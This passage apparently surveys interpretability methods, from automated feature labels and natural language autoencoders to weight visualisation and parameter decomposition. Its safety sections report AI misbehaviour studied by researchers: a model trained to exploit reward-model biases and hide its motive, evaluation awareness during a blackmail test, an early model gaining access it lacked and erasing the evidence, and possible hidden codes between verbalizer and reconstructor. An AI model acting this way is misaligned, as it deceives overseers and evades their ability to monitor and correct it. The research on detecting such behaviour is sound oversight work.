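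Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by measuring directly which tokens activated them, and these had much larger effects than neurons chosen by their labels. In the first layer, swapping the best 20% of neurons had 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So some groups of neurons carried the concepts, but the labels were poor at finding them. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that a neuron may be too small a unit to label.

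Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed writing labels from the output side as well. Their simplest method applies the unembedding directly to the feature's direction **d**:

token scores = W · norm(**d**)

Here W is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the rescaling that the model always applies before multiplying by W. The explainer receives the tokens with the highest and lowest scores and writes a label from them. In a second method, the researchers set the feature to a high value while the model reads random passages, and record which tokens' scores change most.

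For many features, the text that activates them and the tokens they promote are about the same thing. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists one with the label "references to neurons in brain-related contexts", and the tokens it promotes most include "neurons", "neuronal" and "cortical". But Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Both facts are needed to understand its role, which is to bring up war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

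To test a label against inputs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. To test it against outputs, they amplified the feature while the model being studied continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label.

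Each kind of label did better on the test that matched its source. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels written from inputs passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for labels from the unembedding. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, labels from the unembedding passed the output test 57% of the time, compared with 49% for labels written from inputs. On Gemma-2, labels that drew on both sources beat the best single method by 6–10% in both tests.

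Output labels can also help with features that appear to be "dead" because nothing in the available text activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens that such features promote or suppress to find inputs that activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they sampled and 9% of those in MLP layers.

A label intended for steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations) should pass a test of how well it describes the feature's effect on the model's output. A score for how well it describes the feature's inputs is a poor substitute. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores, which are input scores, and a score for how well a label describes the effects of amplifying a feature. One of their features made the model produce words associated with reputation, although its inputs had no simple description.

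### Labels that agents revise

The basic procedure is still widely used. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical pipeline in which a language model is given a sample of texts, writes a description of 10–20 tokens, and receives a correlation score. The more ambitious systems of 2026 treat the first label as a hypothesis, and several allow a neuron to have more than one meaning.

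In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split the first explanation into separate conditions, group these by meaning, and repeatedly rewrite each group's label based on the label's score. They found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and two to three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The final labels had average correlations of 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer, and the rewriting accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of that. The method aims to fit each label only to the passages with that meaning, which is easier than describing the whole neuron in one phrase.

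*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) addresses false alarms more directly. An agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the label where it fails. Matched prompts can catch errors like the one about 2001. In one case, the first label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but tests showed that the feature responded to informal French. All four revised labels scored better than the original.

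The overall results are weaker evidence for the method than the French example, because each original label competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a revision would come first 80% of the time. A revision came first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the process, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

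*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the task. An agent receives a concept and has to find the matching feature by trying out its own texts. The evaluators then test its choice by both activation and steering.

Even accurate labels can be of little use if there are too many. Researchers at Anthropic look at the active features in transcripts of worrying behaviour, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can involve thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In an early experiment, the researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. In one example, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. In the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on this text, the strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the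 strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse at picking out that turn from ten (74%, against 95% for ordinary features).

### Good labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an untrained model gets low label scores, as it should if a high score shows that the model has learned the feature. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The test resembles the randomisation tests that other researchers had applied to saliency maps.

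They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of three random versions. One version was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE.

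In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The random networks could not usefully predict text, yet their features received labels about as good as the trained network's.

This is probably because a word always starts out as the same vector, and the random layers do not erase this information. An SAE can then find features that fire on one particular word, which are easy to label correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract features, but not in the random models. In the control, the same word had no consistent vector, so there was little for a label to describe.

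Some studies have found differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and another group found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use these scores on large models. The nearly equal scores that Korznikov and colleagues obtained from partly random SAEs are also discouraging.

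A high score is evidence that a label predicts where a feature is active in the kind of text used for the test. Testing whether training created the feature requires a comparison with random models, and testing whether the model uses it requires experiments on the output. Heap and colleagues' result does not make the labels false, since "fires on the word *the*" may accurately describe a feature in a random network. They also do not conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features.

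A much stricter test would be to replace the activations of a model's features with values predicted from the labels alone. If the labels captured everything that mattered, the model would behave almost as before. Working towards this test, EleutherAI had a language model predict the activations of SAE features from their labels, with mostly negative results. Some of the error comes from the SAE itself, which loses some information when it reconstructs the model's real activations.

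## Translating internal activations into text

A label for a neuron or feature has to cover every text that activates it. Someone who wants to know what a model represented at one word may have to piece the answer together from thousands of active features. Since 2024, researchers have tried to skip that step by using language models to translate the whole activation vector at a token into ordinary language. A language model converts every input token into a vector, so it can also accept a vector that didn't come from a token.

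### Putting an activation into a prompt

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) and SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024) need no training. The researcher runs a model on some text, copies the activation at one token, and substitutes it for a placeholder in a second prompt. The second prompt might contain "Mozart: Austrian composer", "Lima: capital of Peru", and then the placeholder followed by a colon. If the copied activation represents Princess Diana, the model should continue with something like "British princess".

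The weakness is that the model was never trained on inputs with a late-layer activation in place of a word's vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that copies of a model not trained for the task wrote nonsensical descriptions, and that models trained for it do substantially better.

### Training models to answer questions

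LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make training examples for a model that answers questions about activations. The researchers start with a conversation that includes an instruction, such as a request for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. They take activations from the conversation and pair them with a question whose answer they know from the instruction. For example, the question might be how the assistant engages the user, and the answer would be "by presenting paradoxes about quantum mechanics". The model learns to give that answer from the activations.

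Karvonen and colleagues call such models *activation oracles*. They showed that oracles answer questions better if they are first trained to recover the surrounding text from an activation. In predictive concept decoders, from a team at Transluce, one component converts the activation into a small set of active concepts and a second uses them to answer the question, so each answer is tied to concepts that a reader can inspect.

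All these models learn from examples with known answers, but nobody can look up what an activation encodes. Researchers can therefore train them only on cases they have set up themselves, where an instruction or the text reveals the answer. They can't be sure that a model trained on quantum paradoxes will also be right about other questions, such as whether another model is concealing its reasons.

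The wording of a question can also distort an oracle's answer. An oracle asked whether a model took its user for a Russian speaker can guess the answer from the question alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked to explain an answer about bypassing electronic locks, invented a story about a memorable brand name. The researchers attribute part of this to their minimal training recipe.

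Goel and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from activations to weights. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, changes a model's weights, and the list of changes is as unreadable as the weights themselves. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with many versions of a model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, so they know how each one changed. They then train one small set of additional weights, an adapter, that makes any of these versions describe its own change in words. They can then add the adapter to a version whose change is unknown. They demonstrated this for hidden behaviours and newly learned facts. This method also needs training examples with known answers, and an unusual change may resemble none of them.

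### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method that needs no known answers. An independent researcher, Chalnev, arrived at nearly the same design at about the same time. An NLA has two parts. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a description a few short paragraphs long, and the *reconstructor* estimates the activation from the description alone. A description counts as good if the estimate is close to the original activation.

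If **h** is the original activation and **ĥ** the reconstruction, training minimises

loss = average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

where ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors. The usual measure of success compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation **h̄**:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²

In the imaginary credit model, the activations are (0, 0.5) for applicant A and (0.6, 0.3) for applicant B, with an average of (0.3, 0.4). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.10 for each applicant. Suppose a reconstructor converts A's description, "no shortfall, debt well over the limit", into (0.1, 0.5) and B's, "large shortfall, debt somewhat over", into (0.5, 0.3). The squared error is then 0.01 for each, and the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.01/0.10, or 0.9.

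Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, the target. The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder for that vector, much as in Patchscopes. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that supplied the activation, and a learned linear map converts its last vector into the reconstruction.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor get a warm start before the main training. Claude Opus 4.5 receives snippets of text, cut off at random points, and writes a summary of the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions explain about 0.3–0.4 of the variance in the activations.

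The main training then uses the reconstruction loss. As with Hendricks and colleagues' bird captions, a gradient cannot pass back through randomly drawn words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, each step runs as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and the training program calculates the error.
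3. An update to the verbalizer makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more probable.
4. An ordinary gradient step makes the reconstructor more accurate on these descriptions.

A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start model helps keep the text readable. With this training, the fraction of variance explained rises to 0.6–0.8. The fraction grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain takes several times as much training as the last. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, 1.5 days of training on 16 high-end graphics processors raised it from 0.38 to 0.71.

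The loss does not reward a description for being true, or even for being about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions on five tasks where they could work out what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the context makes it clear. Scores rose over training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86% on one classification task.

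### Three uses and an edited rhyme

Claude Opus 4.6 completes the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a second line that ends in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit. To see whether this reflects a plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's real activation at the line break:

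**h** → **h** + α‖**h**‖ · **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖, where **Δ** = **ĥ**(edited) − **ĥ**(original)

The constant α sets the strength of the edit. When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

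Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token of that code, and the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than a random vector did. The model's answers contained no words from the edit, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

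In the most practical result, the NLA's descriptions helped researchers find a fault in training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to long before the switch, and hardly ever mentioned others. This made the team suspect that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples.

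In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how features contribute to an output, supported the finding that the model used its precalculated answer, because a feature for "ends in 91" was stronger than one for "ends in 92".

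The researchers recommend using an NLA to form a hypothesis, then testing it with a slower method. For the language fault, nobody had thought of translated prompts, so there would have been no obvious question to ask an activation oracle.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently as a result. Developers usually detect this *evaluation awareness* by looking for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer or mention being tested, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

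To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. A language model judged the descriptions, and its verdicts agreed with those of two researchers on 97% of 186 examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the rates:

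| Transcripts | Share with signs of awareness in the descriptions |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. The NLA rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the written rate was zero on 7 of those 10.

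There is no independent record of what the model "believed" to check such figures against, so the researchers instead changed things that should raise or lower the rate. Adding a vector that represents being under test raised the NLA rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate on all six. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural, so that a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

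These results support using the rate for comparisons, but not as an estimate of how often the model is suspicious. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a judge that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that in ordinary text, but exam questions are more likely to cause them. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the NLA rate was lower than the rate of awareness in the written reasoning. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, and the descriptions did not mention testing even right next to a written remark about it.

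### An auditing game

For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 that colleagues had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew its habits exploited flaws in reward models.

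Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found an NLA description of this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

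The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. They also did not find significantly more of the model's odd habits. When an agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it usually found the Oxford study almost immediately with a text search, and the NLA didn't help. The results also depended on the layer, since NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea. The team chose a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there, but an auditor who faces an unknown motive won't have such guidance.

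### False details and hidden codes

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the target was reading. For one passage about Korean history, the description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source that did not appear in the passage. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the quality of the writing declined steadily.

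True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also harms the reconstruction more on average, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and repetition, though they could test this advice only on claims about the text. A claim that the model "suspects a trick" cannot be checked against the text, and such claims may be wrong just as often as claims about the text.

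A more basic worry is that the verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code, because training rewards any text that allows a good reconstruction, even if its apparent meaning is irrelevant. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the variance explained continued to rise. To test for a code in readable descriptions, the researchers had them paraphrased, translated into French or reordered, then reconstructed the activations from the altered text. These changes would disrupt a code that depended on particular words or their order. The variance explained fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow over training. Summaries of two or three sentences caused a much larger drop, but they also removed information.

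A description that passes these tests probably has no code hidden in its wording, but it can still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. In the credit model, a verbalizer could wrongly write "debt is too high" for applicant B and "income is too low" for applicant A. A reconstructor that had learned this pairing would still recover both activations perfectly. Paraphrasing wouldn't reveal the error, because the paraphrase would keep the false meaning that the reconstructor relies on.

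*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment in which the warm start taught the verbalizer to make implausible claims about the text. After reinforcement learning, this NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal one. A judge model found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, whose rate had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and both NLAs' rates are far below those for Opus 4.6. Still, it shows that an NLA can have a good reconstruction score when its text is almost entirely false. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and knowing that token helps a good deal in reconstructing the activation.

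Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same gap between reconstruction and usefulness within a single training run. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All their measures improved during the first 100 rounds, but after that the descriptions became worse at mentioning the method behind a mathematical answer and at revealing when a book was written, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing both worked with Anthropic, so their result is not an independent check.

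Another experiment rewarded true claims directly. A judge model compared each description with the text and its likely continuations, and specific, correct claims raised the reward. When this reward applied throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. A description that had named a university and a Korean language club, both wrongly, turned into one about an "academic event" in a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only in a final 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate without making them nearly as vague. But the judge gives no credit for claims it cannot check, including every claim about the model's inner state.

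### Whether the description needs the activation

A description might be correct without drawing on anything inside the target model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, the descriptions added nothing to what the describer could get from the target's input text alone. A describer may also use its own knowledge. If it can tell from an activation that the text is about the Eiffel Tower, it can add "Paris" even if the target had not represented the city.

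Good scores on such tasks provide little evidence of how the target reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests. They use these tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

An NLA's verbalizer never sees the text, but it could recover nearby words from the activation and describe those. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this "text inversion" and treats it as the usual objection to all such methods. Bazzani and Mossing found that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for one of their NLAs, which read activations from 12 positions. Repeating nearby text could therefore account for most of the score. Their standard NLA's descriptions repeated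 little of the text word for word, sharing on average only 2.8 consecutive tokens with it.

A better test uses information that the text does not state. Researchers have fine-tuned models to play a version of Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* applied verbalizers trained on four original models to the activations of twelve such fine-tuned versions. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14–27% of token positions, although the verbalizers had not been trained on the fine-tuned models. This goes beyond copying the text, but a verbalizer might still infer the word from the hints.

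*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating what fine-tuning had changed. The team gave the NLA the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. If both models read the same text, subtraction should remove much of what comes from the text alone. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models that the NLA had not seen. The researchers work at the University of Southern Denmark, so this is also independent evidence that NLAs can recover hidden information. Unlike Goel and colleagues' method, this one describes how fine-tuning changed the activations rather than the weights.

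Bazzani and Mossing looked for things that a model represents but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, once from the text and once from NLA descriptions of its own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried. The text must have contained the information, because Claude Opus 4.8 could extract it much better than Qwen could. The descriptions apparently brought out something that Qwen's own answers did not. Alternatively, the verbalizer may have drawn some of the inferences itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this their most serious worry, because there is no way to tell which part of an activation led to a given claim.

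The same doubt applies to the auditing game. The NLA's own training data contained nothing about the invented Oxford study, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned about the study. A description that mentions reward-model bias might come from the verbalizer's memory, with the activation serving only as a prompt. This may not matter to an auditor, since the memory came from the suspect model, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know why the model put chocolate in one particular recipe.

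NLAs have done worst at predicting what a model would do under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing adapted the hint test to measure this. Qwen answered a question wrongly after a mark had pointed to the wrong option, and a judge used the NLA's description to predict whether Qwen would have answered correctly without the mark. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the method helped. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would do under other conditions, in which case a better verbalizer would not help.

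### Use in AI laboratories

Anthropic has used NLAs in its safety audits since Opus 4.6. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to get access rights it did not have and then removed the evidence, and the NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. These descriptions are still claims about a model's inner state, so they need other evidence to support them.

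The computation required limits wider use of NLAs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. One remedy is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging made it easier to notice that a model had invented a record, because the signs appeared throughout the invented passage. However, it made it harder to find a Taboo word, which appeared mainly in the description of a single token.

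Demand for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of explaining networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly. The team also investigates misbehaviour after it has happened, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and this often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when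 it acted.

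## Drawing the weights

A natural language autoencoder's descriptions can contain invented details. A model's weights are fixed numbers that anyone with a copy of the model can read exactly, so a picture of them avoids this problem. But a weight is hard to interpret without knowing what it connects.

### Filters in the first layer

A unit in the first layer of a typical image network multiplies each pixel in a small patch by a weight and adds up the results. Each weight belongs to one pixel and one colour channel (red, green or blue), so the weights themselves form a small picture, called a filter. Here is an invented filter for greyscale images:

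| | | |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose white is 1 and black is 0. A patch with a white left column and black elsewhere gives a total of 3, while an all-white patch gives 3 − 3 = 0. The unit therefore responds to a vertical edge with its bright side on the left. If we draw positive weights in white and negative ones in black, the filter looks like that edge.

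This stops working one layer up, where each position in a unit's grid has one weight for every type of unit in the layer below, often hundreds instead of three for the colours. A reader can't interpret a weight of 0.4 between unit 89 and unit 342 without knowing what the two units detect. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to reading a compiled computer program, in which the values no longer have names.

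A quick remedy is to compress the hundreds of weights at each position into three numbers and display these as red, green and blue. The pictures show whether a unit has learned an orderly spatial pattern, but not what the pattern is for.

### Labelling both ends of a weight

To supply the missing names, Voss and colleagues used feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that strongly excites a chosen unit or combination of units. They worked mainly with InceptionV1, an image classifier. For a unit that detects cars, the procedure is:

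1. Take the car unit's grid of weights.
2. At each position in the grid, collect the weights from all the units below into one vector.
3. Synthesise an image that excites this combination of units.
4. Put each image in its place in the grid.

The finished grid shows windows above wheels, so the weights combine detectors for parts of a car in roughly the right arrangement. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls a group of features joined by weights in this way a *circuit*. The grid is less reliable if one position responds to several very different things, because it can show only one image per position.

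The connection of interest often runs through several layers. Voss and colleagues then multiply the weights along each route and add up the products to get *expanded weights*. In the credit model, the weight from income to h1 is −1 and the weight from h1 to the score is −2, so the expanded weight from income to the score is 2. The expanded weight is also 2 for savings, and it is −1 for debt.

These numbers equal applicant B's gradients but not applicant A's, because A's income and savings are high enough that h1 stays at zero. Expanded weights don't account for whether units like h1 are active for a given input. Voss and colleagues calculate them as gradients after replacing every nonlinear function, such as ReLU, with the closest linear one.

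The simplification can be useful. One InceptionV1 unit gets its strongest inputs from five units that distinguish black-and-white from colour. Expanding its weights one layer further back shows that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre of the patch.

For other units it hides the main effect. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond when one side of a patch has finer detail than the other, whichever side that is. If *p* and *q* are the amounts of fine detail on the two sides, a simple version is

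response = ReLU(*p* − *q*) + ReLU(*q* − *p*)

The expanded weight for *p* is 1 − 1 = 0, and for *q* it is −1 + 1 = 0. A drawing of these weights would be blank, although the unit responds to every difference between the two sides. Taking the gradient for a particular image avoids the cancellation, but the resulting picture applies only to that image.

There are also far too many weights to draw. Voss and colleagues usually show the largest and say they do not know how much the small ones matter. Even a large expanded weight can mislead if the network uses superposition. When two unrelated features have overlapping directions, multiplying the weights produces an interference weight, a connection between the features that has no useful role in the computation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines this problem.

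### Weights as lists of words

In a language model, the input and output tokens are the units with an obvious meaning. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector of weights to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding gives a list of words the neuron promotes, as it did for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' feature directions. The logit lens multiplies activations by the unembedding in the same way.

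Dar and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this from MLP output vectors to a transformer's other parameters. Some matrices need a translation at both ends. An attention head, for instance, reads from the residual stream at one position and writes to it at another. If **M** is the matrix that does this, **E** contains the vector for each input token and **U** is the unembedding, then

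token table = **U** · **M** · **E**

Each entry shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another. A high entry for "Paris" and "France" would mean that attending to "Paris" makes "France" more likely. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the full table has about 2.5 billion entries, and people read only the largest.

The method needs no input text and no training. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then projected the changes in its weights into the vocabulary. The resulting words expressed opinions about films. Goel and colleagues' adapters also put weight changes into words, but they must first be trained on many fine-tuned models.

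Word lists are easiest to trust for weights near the output. A neuron in an early layer may write information that only later layers use, such as whether a quotation is still open, and its list of promoted tokens may not reflect that. Like expanded weights, the lists also ignore the nonlinear steps between the weights and the output.

Another difficulty is choosing which vectors to translate, since a single row of a matrix may mix several functions. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD), a standard technique in linear algebra, rewrites a matrix as

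**M** = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures the input along the direction **v** and produces output along the direction **u**, scaled by a strength σ. The strongest term comes first. Millidge and Black applied this to GPT-2 in 2022 and found that projecting the directions into the vocabulary often gave lists of words with a common theme. Removing a direction mainly affected words related to its theme. But it was surprisingly hard to change the model's final output this way, apparently because several layers did similar work.

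SVD has two mathematical limits. If two terms have nearly the same strength, their directions are almost arbitrary, because a slight change to the matrix can mix them. The number of terms cannot exceed the rank of the matrix, which is 64 for a GPT-2 attention head, so SVD cannot separate features stored in superposition if there are more of them than the rank. Researchers still use SVD because it takes little compute. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate several computations within one attention head, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes SVD for MLP layers as an alternative to training sparse autoencoders.

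### Splitting the parameters into parts

*Parameter decomposition* tries to split a model's weights into parts that each match something the model does. In the credit model, one part could contain the weights that penalise low income and savings, and another the weights that penalise debt. Applicant B's score depends on both parts, but one could shrink or delete the first part without changing applicant A's score.

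*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed that the parts should add up to the original weights, that each input should need as few of them as possible, and that each part should be simple. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which parts mattered for an input. But each part was as large as the whole model, so the method needed a great deal of computing resources.

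*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the parts smaller and tested them by random removal. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then adapted this approach to transformers. The 2026 version, from the company Goodfire, is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as

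**W** ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + **u**₃**v**₃ᵀ + …

This resembles SVD, but there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by a strength *m* and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same for any choice of strengths with

*g* ≤ *m* ≤ 1

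A part with *g* = 1 must stay fully on, while one with *g* = 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. Penalties keep the values of *g* low and discourage parts that are important on too many inputs.

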